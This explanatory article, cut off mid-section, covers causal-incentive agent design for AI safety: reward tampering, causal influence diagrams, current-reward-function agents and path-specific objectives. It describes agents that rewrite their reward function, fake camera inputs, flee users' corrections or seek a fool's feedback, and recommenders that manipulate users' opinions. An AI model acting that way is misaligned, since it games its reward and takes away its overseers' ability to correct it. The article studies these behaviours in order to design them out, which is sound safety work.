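# Causal-incentive agent design and its decline after the rise of language-model agents

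## Reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

Causal-incentive agent design is an approach to AI safety in which the designer draws a causal graph of an agent's decisions, its rewards and how the two connect. The designer uses the graph to find ways the agent could gain reward through harmful behaviour, then changes the training objective to remove those incentives. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at the University of Oxford developed the approach between 2019 and 2022, mainly to address reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its own reward. After 2022, research on this kind of misbehaviour moved largely to experiments on language models. Few laboratories built on the new objectives, though work on the causal theory of agents continued.

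A few researchers wrote the early papers. Tom Everitt worked on them at DeepMind with Marcus Hutter, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Shane Legg, and Ryan Carey worked on them at Oxford. In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussing with Everitt in 2019 whether the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl might bear on AI safety. In late 2020 the two founded what became the Causal Incentives Working Group, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Carey was based, soon credited the group with four papers in major AI conferences and journals. Most of the definitions below come from two of these papers, one on incentives in general and one on reward tampering.

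### Reward hacking and reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which changes the state. The agent then receives a reward, a number that depends on the new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, takes the rewards as given, on the assumption that the designer has assigned them to states so that maximising them completes the task.

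Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the machinery that produces rewards in a real system the reward process. It typically includes a program that implements the reward function and sensors that give the program information about the world, and it may include a channel through which a user can correct or retrain the function. The agent optimizes the observed reward, which is the output of this process. The observed reward can diverge from the intended reward, which would track the task the designer had in mind.

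Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Often the reward process runs as its designer built it but mistakenly gives some states a high reward, and the agent goes to those states. Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent changes the reward process itself. Older writing often calls it wireheading.

An agent can tamper with the reward function or with the function's inputs. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable enough agent could use it to set its own score. In the best-known biological case, from 1954, Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat. When people train the reward function by giving feedback, an agent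 can also change the function indirectly by influencing their feedback.

Everitt and colleagues built a grid world small enough to analyse completely, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the reward per rock and per diamond. Each parameter is a tile on the grid, and the agent flips its sign by standing on it. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it resets both parameters to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The user hopes the agent will visit the user's tile, receive the correction and gather diamonds. An optimal standard agent instead sets both parameters to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

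Input tampering falsifies the data that the reward function receives without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In the grid version of this problem, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can place fake diamonds over its own view. The best policy for a reward maximiser is to cover its view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to do this, because it may lose information it needs for planning. It no longer has that reason if they use separate cameras.

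The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easily a designer can examine the target. A reward function is a program, so the designer can run it on any input. The relation between the world and a sensor reading is much harder to query because its input is the state of the world.

Neither kind of tampering can be identified in a bare Markov decision process, where a parameter tile is just another feature of the state. An action counts as tampering only once the designer has specified which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the user was relying on (in the first grid, that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on the parameter tiles). These choices depend on the designer's judgement, which is one reason the researchers wanted a notation that makes such assumptions explicit.

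### Causal influence diagrams

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to work out what a system trained on a given objective would have an incentive to do.

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three types of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Diamond utility nodes stand for what the agent maximises; no arrows leave them, and if there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum. Round chance nodes stand for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the variable at its tail may causally influence the one at its head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, and means the agent knows the variable when it decides. Each missing arrow is an assumption that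 one variable doesn't directly influence another, or that the agent doesn't know a variable when it decides.

In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a minimal example with one step of reinforcement learning. Arrows run from the state S₁ and the action A₁ to the next state S₂, and from S₂ to the reward R₂. An information link runs from S₁ to A₁ because the agent observes the state before acting.

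The arrows must represent causation, not just correlation. Carey's thesis gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time and grass that is usually healthy when the sprinkler runs. Finding the grass healthy raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90%, but transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn leaves it at 50%. An agent that acts to change the world needs the second kind of probability, which an ordinary influence diagram defines only for the effects of the agent's own decisions.

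A diagram alone contains no numbers, so to calculate with it, Everitt and colleagues add a structural causal influence model (SCIM). Each variable in the model has its own source of randomness, independent of the others. Each chance and utility node also has a function that determines its value from its parents and its random input. Decision nodes have no function because the agent supplies one as a policy, which may use only the variables with information links into the decision and the decision's own random input. Once a policy is specified, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model in Pearl's sense.

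Putting all the randomness into separate inputs makes it possible to hold them fixed and ask how the same episode would have gone if one variable had been different. The definition of an incentive relies on such questions. Carey notes that they are contentious when they mix two contradictory interventions in one episode, because no experiment could test the assumptions needed to answer them from data. A designer who only wants to read the graph can mostly avoid answering them.

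### The instrumental control incentive

Under the first attempted definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set it at will, a gain that decision theorists call the value of control. This definition is too broad to predict behaviour well. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the first paper in this line of research, had already said that control incentives should extend only to what the agent can influence.

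The instrumental control incentive adds that restriction. Take a diagram with a single decision D, a variable X and total utility U. Let c be a context, meaning a set of values for everything the agent observes before it decides. Write X(d) for the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Write U(X(d)) for the utility that would have followed if X had taken that value while the agent's real decision went on affecting everything else as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some context c that can occur and some alternative decision d give

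E[ U(X(d)) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ].

In a plain-language post for the working group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other through every other channel. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, then influencing X is a means to utility and the incentive is present.

Checking this inequality requires a full model, with functions and probabilities that a designer seldom has. *Agent Incentives* shows that the designer can get much of the answer from the diagram's arrows. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive.

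If no path leads from D through X to U, then either no path leads from D to X or none leads from X to U. In the first case, X(d) equals X for every d. In the second, changing X does not change U. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal for any policy and any choice of functions, so the incentive cannot exist. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct functions and probabilities that create the incentive in any diagram with such a path. So no test based on the arrows alone can correctly rule out the incentive for more variables than this one.

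The restriction to a single decision does not rule out agents that take many actions, because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. However, one can then no longer tell which of the agent's actions an incentive applies to.

### A recommender that can change its users

The standard worked example is a recommender system that picks a series of posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Its diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the recommender observes when it chooses the posts. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions, which also depend on the original ones.

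Apart from the decision itself, the only nodes on a directed path from the posts to the clicks are the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves. The original opinions and the model of them have value of control, since the recommender would do better with a user who was more likely to click to begin with, but it cannot change them. The influenced opinions are the concern because, if a more emotional user is easier to predict, the recommender can get clicks by choosing posts that stir up emotion.

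*Agent Incentives* remedies this by basing the recommender's utility on predicted clicks. A separately trained model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions intact. Posts still influence opinions in the new diagram, but no path leads from the influenced opinions to utility, so the recommender has no incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, which is desirable because it leads the recommender to show posts people like.

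A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, an online critique of this redesign, illustrates the definition with a system that suggests five posts one after another to a user who leaves at the first suggestion they decline. The user clicks a cat post half the time. They click a panda post only 40% of the time, but after one click they become so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post. Five cat posts yield about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts yield 2, so a click maximiser shows pandas. In the definition's terms, the panda series is the actual decision and the cat series is the alternative d. If the user's opinion stayed as the cat series would have left it, the panda posts would average about 0.66 clicks. This differs from 2, so there is an incentive on the user's opinion. Under the redesigned objective, the panda series is worth only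 0.66, so the recommender shows cats.

Building the redesigned system is harder than drawing its diagram, because the click predictor must not have learned the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions. The researchers propose training it on how each post performs when shown by itself. The same commenter objects that learning from one post per user would discard most of the available data and might produce a much worse recommender.

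An agent can also influence something without having an incentive to. If every available post shifts opinions, the redesigned recommender will shift opinions whatever it picks. Armstrong and Gorman similarly argued that an agent can act as though it were manipulating a variable when that variable is correlated with its utility. Everitt and Carey's group agreed that the lack of an incentive does not make a variable safe from side effects. They had originally used the term "control incentive", and they added the word "instrumental" to mark the difference.

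### What a path does and does not establish

The path test can only rule out incentives. If the diagram is right and has no path, no agent maximising that utility in that environment has an instrumental control incentive on the variable, however capable it is. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. In the tampering grid, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still contain the path through the function, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. The arrows also do not show how strong an incentive is.

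Even when an agent has an incentive, that does not determine which policy it will choose. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama and will watch anything that matches that preference or is addictive. The system earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Two optimal policies earn 1 every time, one that always matches the user's taste and one that always shows addictive content. The diagram and the incentive to get the user to watch are the same for both. The paper defines intention in terms of why an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive concerns what optimal policies can gain or lose through a variable. It proves that the same path test applies to intention, so a missing path also rules out that the agent acted in order to bring about the outcome.

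Designers can tolerate this one-sidedness because they want to show that a bad incentive is absent, which the graph lets them do. The graph is less useful for predicting whether an existing system will misbehave.

Everitt and colleagues model reward tampering by giving the reward function at each step its own chance node (Θ₁, Θ₂, ...). An arrow runs from the agent's action to the next reward function's node, because the action can change that function. The agent can then earn reward by changing the state of the world (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), which is what the user wants, or by changing the reward function (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂), which is reward tampering. Input tampering has a similar path, through a node for the relation between the world and the observation.

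Isolating or encrypting the reward process might block such routes for a while, but Everitt and colleagues did not expect these barriers to hold against ever more capable agents. They preferred to change the objective so that the agent has no incentive to tamper but still has an incentive to influence the state. Several people had already proposed ways to do this without causal diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues found that every proposal they examined removed a causal link from the tampering path. In one of them, current-reward-function optimization, the agent evaluates predicted future states with Θ₁, the reward function already in force when it acts, which its actions therefore cannot change.

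## Objectives based on the current reward function

Current-reward-function optimization changes one subscript in the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process in which the agent can alter the reward function. They split the state into the reward parameters Θₜ, which are the reward function's settings at step t, and the proper state Sₜ, which is everything else, such as the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds. The reward at step t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so the reward function scores the proper state using the settings in force at that step.

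In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the formula is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Both parameters can change from one step to the next.

### How the ordinary objective rewards tampering

Call the present step k and the last step of the episode m. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

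or Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for short, with t running from k to m. An action can raise this sum by improving the later states, for instance by pushing a diamond towards the goal area. It can also raise the sum by changing the later parameters. In the causal influence diagram, paths run from the action A₁ through Θ₂ to the reward R₂ and, since altered settings tend to last, on to R₃. One visit to a parameter tile therefore pays at every later step, while the user, who cares about the rocks and diamonds and hardly ever about the parameters, gets nothing from it.

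Reward earned through the states and reward earned through the settings count equally in the sum. Everitt and Hutter (2018) formalize this in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* for agents whose reward signal lies between 0 and 1. Any history in which the signal is always 1 is optimal for an ordinary agent, regardless of what the agent corrupted to achieve it.

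### Changing one subscript

A current-reward-function agent maximises

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ),

or Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It still predicts how the states will unfold, but it scores all of them by the settings in force now. Since Θₖ comes before the action Aₖ, no arrow can run from the action to it. The agent would gain from a more generous Θₖ but has no means of getting one.

The agent needs a model of its environment. For each policy it might follow, it uses the model to predict the resulting states, scores each state with the current reward function and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step it repeats the procedure with the reward function that is in place at that point. If the user has corrected the function, the agent pursues the corrected goal from then on.

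Everitt and colleagues trace the idea, which predates the diagrams, to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2007 he was designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He had them judge simulated futures by their current reward function. Everitt and Hutter later called this method simulation optimization. An agent that uses it evaluates the simulated futures itself, whereas an ordinary agent simulates the evaluations it will receive.

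A user might prefer the agent to follow its original reward function throughout. This raises much the same questions as following the current function, because the agent would have to store the original somewhere and act on its current memory of it.

### What the agent needs to know

The method requires that the agent be able to run the reward function on hypothetical states, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. This is often feasible because the reward function is usually a program. The program's input must also match how the agent represents the world, which a designer might arrange by training the reward function on the agent's own representation. In the grid, the agent needs only the reward formula and the locations of the tiles that hold the parameters.

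Planning with a model is not enough by itself. Many model-based agents learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have observed, and maximizing those predictions can be mistaken for current-reward-function optimization. If such an agent accidentally steps onto the parameter tiles a few times while exploring, a good reward predictor will learn that stepping there leads to more reward, and the agent will start to seek out the tiles. The current reward function is not learned from those rewards, so it gives a state with three rocks in the goal area the same score however the agent got there.

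In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a small demonstration that borrows a mechanism from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can change some of the rules by pushing words around the level. The grid held more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could collect the most reward by first pushing the word that determined which objects earned reward and then gathering rocks. A standard agent soon learned to do this. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at the user's task of gathering diamonds.

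This agent learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current parameters determined which of the two it maximised. It did not plan with a model. A year earlier, Everitt and Hutter had called a model-free version of the method an open question because a learned value function mixes the prediction of events with their evaluation. The demonstration avoided this problem because its designers already knew the two quantities that any reward function in the grid would count, but designers have such knowledge for few tasks. Everitt and colleagues expected most model-based algorithms to be fairly easy to convert and model-free ones to be harder.

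### Agents that foresee a change of goal

An agent that always follows its current reward function can end up undoing its own work. Suppose the agent is rewarded for bringing both rocks and diamonds to a goal area, but at some later step rocks stop counting. The agent carries rocks to the goal area until that step, then pushes them out to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, hence the "TI" in the names of the two designs that deal with it.

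A TI-considering agent judges outcomes by Θₖ, but it predicts that its later actions will serve Θₖ₊₁, Θₖ₊₂ and so on. It plans by backwards induction. For the last decision of the episode, it works out which action it would take in every possible state under every parameter setting. It then does the same for each earlier decision, taking the later choices as given, until it reaches the present.

Everitt and colleagues draw this as a game between several agents, one for each step. The diagram contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where R₃ is the step 1 agent's reward, calculated using Θ₁. The present agent can no longer raise its score by switching to a more generous function, but its score can fall if a changed function makes its successor act differently. It therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that capable agents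 would tend to protect their goals.

Whether an agent should preserve its reward function depends on who is trying to change it. A TI-considering agent guards the function against accidents and hackers, and avoids damaging it when improving its own code. For the same reason, it resists a user who wants to correct a mistake in the function. Protecting the function from the user is itself a form of interference with the reward process, so this design removes one incentive to tamper but introduces another.

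### Agents that plan as if the goal will last

A TI-ignoring agent also evaluates the future by Θₖ, but it plans as if all its later actions will serve Θₖ. If Θₖ₊₁ is different, the agent switches to Θₖ₊₁ and again plans as if all its later actions will serve Θₖ₊₁.

Everitt and Hutter expressed the difference between the two designs with Pearl's do-operator, which denotes setting a variable by intervention. If u is the agent's current utility function, a TI-considering agent picks the policy π that maximises E[u | do(πₖ = π)], the expected utility of adopting π at step k, including the effects of anything that later replaces it. A TI-ignoring agent maximises E[u | do(πₖ = πₖ₊₁ = … = π)], the expected utility if π were never replaced. A policy that does well only as long as nothing replaces it scores high under the TI-ignoring formula and low under the TI-considering one.

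This agent requires two diagrams, one of the world and one of the model the agent uses to plan. The world diagram is the same as for the TI-considering agent. In the planning model, the next decision A₂ is chosen to maximize reward under Θ₁ whatever Θ₂ is, so knowing Θ₂ doesn't help and the information link from Θ₂ to A₂ can be removed. Without that link, no path leads from Θ₂ to any reward that the step-1 agent counts, so the agent has no reason to change the reward function or to stop the user from changing it.

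The names of the designs changed from one version of the work to the next. The 2018 report has "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware" agents, shortened to "corruption aware" and "corruption unaware" in Everitt's doctoral thesis of the same year. They became "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware" in the August 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper, and "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring" in the 2021 revision. "Ignoring" is more accurate than "unaware" because the agent may have observed many changes to its reward function and only has to leave them out of its planning.

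Some learning algorithms have one of these properties without being designed to. Q-learning tends to ignore later changes, while SARSA tends to consider them. A designer who wants a TI-ignoring agent must also prevent it from learning the more accurate model from experience.

Everitt and Hutter note that an unaware agent will let its designers turn it into an aware one, but an aware agent will resist being made unaware. They also point out that foreseeing changes to its reward function gives an agent with the ordinary objective no reason to preserve any particular function, because its goal is to maximise the incoming signal whatever function computes it.

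### Correction, repair and restraint

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish weak from strong corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the user able to do so, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid hard-to-reverse actions that the user might later object to.

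TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but in general not strongly so. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for making diamonds and can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It correctly predicts that the user will want no more after a million diamonds and will change the reward function accordingly. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function always favors more diamonds. The agent doesn't resist when the user changes the function, but the process continues to make diamonds.

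Because of the same indifference, the agent doesn't avoid changing its own reward function. If the shortest route to a rock crosses a parameter tile, the agent takes that route, flips the parameter and from then on pursues a different goal. A designer can discourage this by adding a penalty to the reward function for standing on those tiles. Everitt and colleagues left open whether anyone could write such penalties reliably for a more complex environment.

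Designers can also combine the two designs in an agent that ignores changes to one of its components and considers changes to another. For example, the agent might ignore changes to its reward function, so that the user can edit the function freely, but still protect its model of the environment.

### The grid worked through

In the 2019 version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward parameters start at the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. A standard agent flips the rock parameter to +1 and gathers everything, while an agent of either current-reward design has an incentive to gather diamonds. The revised version has a tile for the user and a mistaken reward for rocks. The user therefore needs to correct the agent, and the two designs behave differently.

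The table below shows the consequences of the reward formula when the parameters start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, the reverse of what the user wants. The published drawings of the grid show one diamond and either two or three rocks; the table uses three rocks and assumes that everything fits in the goal area. Each reward is for a single step after the agent has finished moving things. Intended reward counts each diamond as +1 and each rock as −1, whatever the tiles show.

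| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | 4 | −2 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | 3 rocks | 3 | −3 |
| TI-ignoring, correction never arrives | −1, +1 | 3 rocks | 3 | −3 |
| TI-ignoring, correction arrives | +1, −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

With two rocks the numbers are smaller, but the order of the rows by intended reward is the same.

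The standard agent steps on the diamond tile, which makes everything valuable, and avoids the user's tile. The TI-considering agent avoids all of these tiles. Its current reward function values rocks, and if it visited the user, it would later push them back out. By the user's measure, it does slightly worse than the standard agent, which tampers, because it pursues a mistaken goal and avoids having it corrected.

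The TI-ignoring agent does no better unless the correction reaches it. It has no reason to look for the user, because it doesn't value having a better reward function. It serves the user only if its route happens to cross the user's tile or if the user comes to it. Its route could also cross the diamond tile, leaving both parameters at +1. The agent would then fill the goal area with rocks and a diamond, exactly as the standard agent does, and the user would be just as badly off even though the agent had no incentive to tamper. The design gives the user an agent that doesn't interfere with correction, but the user still has to notice the mistake and deliver the correction.

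### Three assumptions about the reward function

The argument for TI-ignoring agents assumes there is no path from the later reward function to the rewards the agent counts now. The 2021 revision states that the reward function must be private, uninformative and state-based for this to hold. Each of these conditions can fail in realistic settings.

A reward function is private if its settings affect the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions. It is no longer private when someone else can read those settings and respond to them. In open-source game theory, for example, programs read each other's code before playing against each other. A program may get the other side to agree to a bargain by rewriting its own reward function so that it would honour the bargain. The causal diagram then has an arrow from Θ₂ to S₃, and even an agent that ignores how changing Θ₂ affects its own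 later choices can gain by changing it.

A reward function is uninformative if the agent can learn nothing useful about the world from its later settings that it couldn't learn otherwise. Suppose the user can see the whole grid and the agent only part of it, and the user sets the diamond parameter to −1 whenever the diamond is stuck in a corner. The agent can then learn from the parameter whether a trip to the diamond is worthwhile. The information link from Θ₂ to A₂ is now relevant, so it must stay in the diagram, and the agent has an incentive to keep the signal readable and to get the user to send it. This incentive is mild compared with the incentive to tamper for reward, but the agent is no longer indifferent to what happens to the reward function.

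The state-based condition requires the current reward function to score only the proper state and to attach no value to its own later settings. Everitt and Hutter made a similar assumption in 2018, that the reward function neither rewards nor punishes corruption of itself, and noted that this is not always true. For example, an automated system administrator might earn reward for keeping every file on a computer unaltered. If the reward function is one of those files, the agent has a reason to block the designer's update. The agent is planning correctly, but its current reward function penalizes its own replacement. A penalty for standing on a parameter tile avoids this problem because the agent's position is part of the proper state.

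Whether these conditions hold depends on the environment and on what the designer wrote into the reward function. Changing the subscript in the objective does not guarantee them, so a designer has to check each one for each system.

### Learning the reward function from feedback

Designers often can't write down a reward function, so they train one while the agent is working. The user gives feedback D₁, D₂ and so on, such as choices between pairs of behaviours, and a reward model turns all the feedback so far into the parameters Θₜ. The agent can therefore change its reward function by influencing the feedback.

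Everitt and colleagues illustrate this by adding two characters to the grid. An expert reports the user's true preferences, and a fool approves of everything. A simple reward model treats either one's answer as correct, so a standard agent usually does best by asking the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

Protecting the current reward function doesn't help here, because feedback is meant to change it. If the expert and the fool both chase the agent to deliver their opinions, a TI-considering agent runs from both. Once the expert catches it, it flees only from the fool, but if the fool catches it first, it flees from the expert for the rest of the episode. A TI-ignoring agent flees from neither, and chance determines which one it meets, so the designer has to make sure that good feedback is much more likely to reach it than bad feedback.

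Two further designs do give the agent a reason to look for good feedback. In direct learning, which the 2019 version called uninfluenceable reward modeling, the rewards depend on the user's true preferences Θ*. The agent never observes Θ* and so never knows exactly how much reward it has earned. It treats feedback as evidence and updates its beliefs about Θ* by Bayes' rule. Since feedback is an effect of the preferences and not a cause of them, no action that influences the feedback can change the rewards, except by leaving the agent better or worse informed. Nor can a Bayesian agent plan to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Whatever policy π it follows,

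E[ P(Θ* = θ | all later states and feedback) | π ] = P(Θ* = θ),

which means that the belief it expects to hold afterwards equals the belief it holds now. If it knows that the fool always approves, it learns nothing from the fool's approval and has no reason to ask for it. It does have a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, which a TI-ignoring agent lacks.

The designer has to supply the likelihood P(Dₜ | Sₜ, Θ*), which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the situation and the user's true preferences, Θ*. The agent can't learn this from data because it never sees Θ*. The likelihood must also cover situations in which the agent has already corrupted the feedback, which are the hardest to describe in advance. If the designer gives a fool and an expert equal credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers. It may also become confident in the wrong preferences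 and lose interest in further correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the likelihood, so that designers can at least repair it.

A counterfactual reward function asks less of the likelihood. The designer picks a policy that is known to be safe, perhaps one trained to modest competence in a sealed-off simulation. To judge a plan, the agent

1. predicts the states and feedback that the plan would produce;
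2. uses them to update its beliefs about the user and the environment;
3. works out what feedback the user would have given if the safe policy had been acting all along;
4. trains the reward model on this hypothetical feedback, and scores the states of the actual plan with the result.

In the grid, the safe policy might stay in the left half of the map, where only the expert lives. The agent may go anywhere and meet the fool, but the expert's answers determine the reward. The agent still uses real feedback as evidence of what the hypothetical feedback would have been, so it has a reason to keep the real feedback accurate. The reward model doesn't need to correct the hypothetical feedback for tampering, because none occurs under the safe policy.

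The designer now needs a safe policy and a causal model good enough to answer questions about what would have happened. Stuart Armstrong proposed a less demanding approach for question-answering systems in 2017. The designer chooses at random whether anyone reads the system's answer, and trains the system on the cases in which nobody does.

A numerical example in the 2019 version compares the designs. An episode has three steps, the user prefers diamonds, and the expert has already said so. A search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, rocks are always available, and the fool always answers "rocks". The agent earns 1 for each find that matches the latest feedback. Looking for diamonds twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 under every design. Asking the fool and then picking up a rock is worth 1 to a standard agent, so it asks the fool. The same plan is worth 0 to a TI-ignoring agent,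 which scores the rock by the feedback it already had. It is also worth 0 under direct learning with a correct likelihood, and under a counterfactual reward function whose safe policy never visits the fool.

All three redesigned agents pass this test, but different problems could make them fail it. The TI-ignoring agent is the simplest but may carelessly take away the user's ability to give feedback. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions offer strong corrigibility only if someone has specified the likelihood or the counterfactual model well enough. Everitt and colleagues proposed running all three together and letting them vote on, or veto, each other's plans.

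### Rewarding beliefs about the state

Current-reward-function optimization does not prevent input tampering, because the current function will give a high reward to a faked camera image. In the diagram, Θᴼ is the relation between the world and the observation, and the tampering path is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

As in the earlier fix, the agent could evaluate predicted states using the current relation Θᴼ₁. Everitt and colleagues rejected this because the designer would have to supply that relation, which is usually very complex and outside the designer's control.

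Belief-based rewards, called model-based rewards in the 2019 version of the paper, follow a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2012. The agent replaces R(Oₜ) in its objective with R(Sₜ), where Sₜ is the state it believes will come about, and uses observations only as evidence about the state. If it considers covering its camera with a picture of a diamond, it can predict that the goal area will still be empty, so the plan would earn no reward. It also has a reason to keep the camera clear, because it needs the view to navigate.

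The agent might falsify its own beliefs, like someone who steps into a machine that makes the world seem perfect. Everitt and colleagues give the same answer as before. The agent chooses its action using its present beliefs about future states, and it presently believes that a deluded future self would be wrong. A designer could create the problem by rewarding the agent for what it will believe later, so the implementation has to use the agent's beliefs at the time it chooses.

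This argument treats the planner and its world model as one agent. In real model-based systems, the planner is often a separate component that searches for plans the learned model scores highly, and it regularly finds ones that exploit the model's errors and fail in the world. Everitt and colleagues accept that the planner alone may have bad incentives towards the model, but they consider this less dangerous than reward tampering because an agent that plans with false predictions is usually ineffective.

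The designer's larger problem is finding the right belief to reward. People may be unable to read the agent's internal state, the agent may change how it represents the world as it learns, and it may not clearly distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. The designer could train a reward model on the agent's internal state and keep retraining it as that state changes, but this brings back the problems of learning from feedback.

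### From principles to algorithms

The designs are compatible because each changes a different part of the agent. Current-reward-function optimization and the feedback methods determine which reward function is used, and belief-based rewards determine what it evaluates. Whether the agent considers or ignores later changes depends on how it predicts its own behaviour. For example, a designer could in principle combine belief-based rewards with a counterfactual reward function and have the agent ignore changes to the counterfactual model.

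In 2019 nearly all of this existed only as diagrams, pseudo-code and small worked examples. DeepMind added the rocks-and-diamonds grid to *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of small test environments, in August of that year, according to the collection's changelog, so others could try their own agents on it. Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to turn the principles into practical, scalable reinforcement-learning algorithms and check that these behave well where several kinds of reward tampering are possible. They hoped the principles would eventually become standard practice for building capable agents.

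## Path-specific objectives

Current-reward-function optimization protects the reward function from the agent, and the recommender redesign based on predicted clicks protects users' opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) that both rely on the same construction. The designer marks a part of the environment that the agent should not use to gain reward. The agent then trains on a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects on the reward only along causal paths that avoid the marked part.

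### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily turn out badly). A person's political beliefs are a likely example. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a recommender should reward, and a system that sets out to change people's beliefs could do a lot of damage.

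A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A reward can also be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program may also remove the penalty for rewriting it. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, since a trading system that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation. Sometimes the designer wants a division of roles, much as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. In all these cases, leaving the state out of the reward function isn't enough, because the agent may still use the state to change something the function rewards.

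Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart with the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and rough use. They also borrow a distinction from computer security between accidents and attacks. Making users type a project's name before deleting it protects against accidents but not intruders, while a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit states that accidents seldom harm but that an agent could harm deliberately.

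A path-specific objective leaves the agent free to affect the delicate state, whereas an impact measure penalizes the agent for moving a variable away from some baseline. Carey points out that this penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, since the agent gains by keeping it near the baseline. A designer may want this incentive when content creators are drawing users towards extremism, because it gives the recommender a reason to suppress their posts. A path-specific objective is a better fit when users are simply discovering new interests, since it lets their preferences drift.

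### Cutting the arrows

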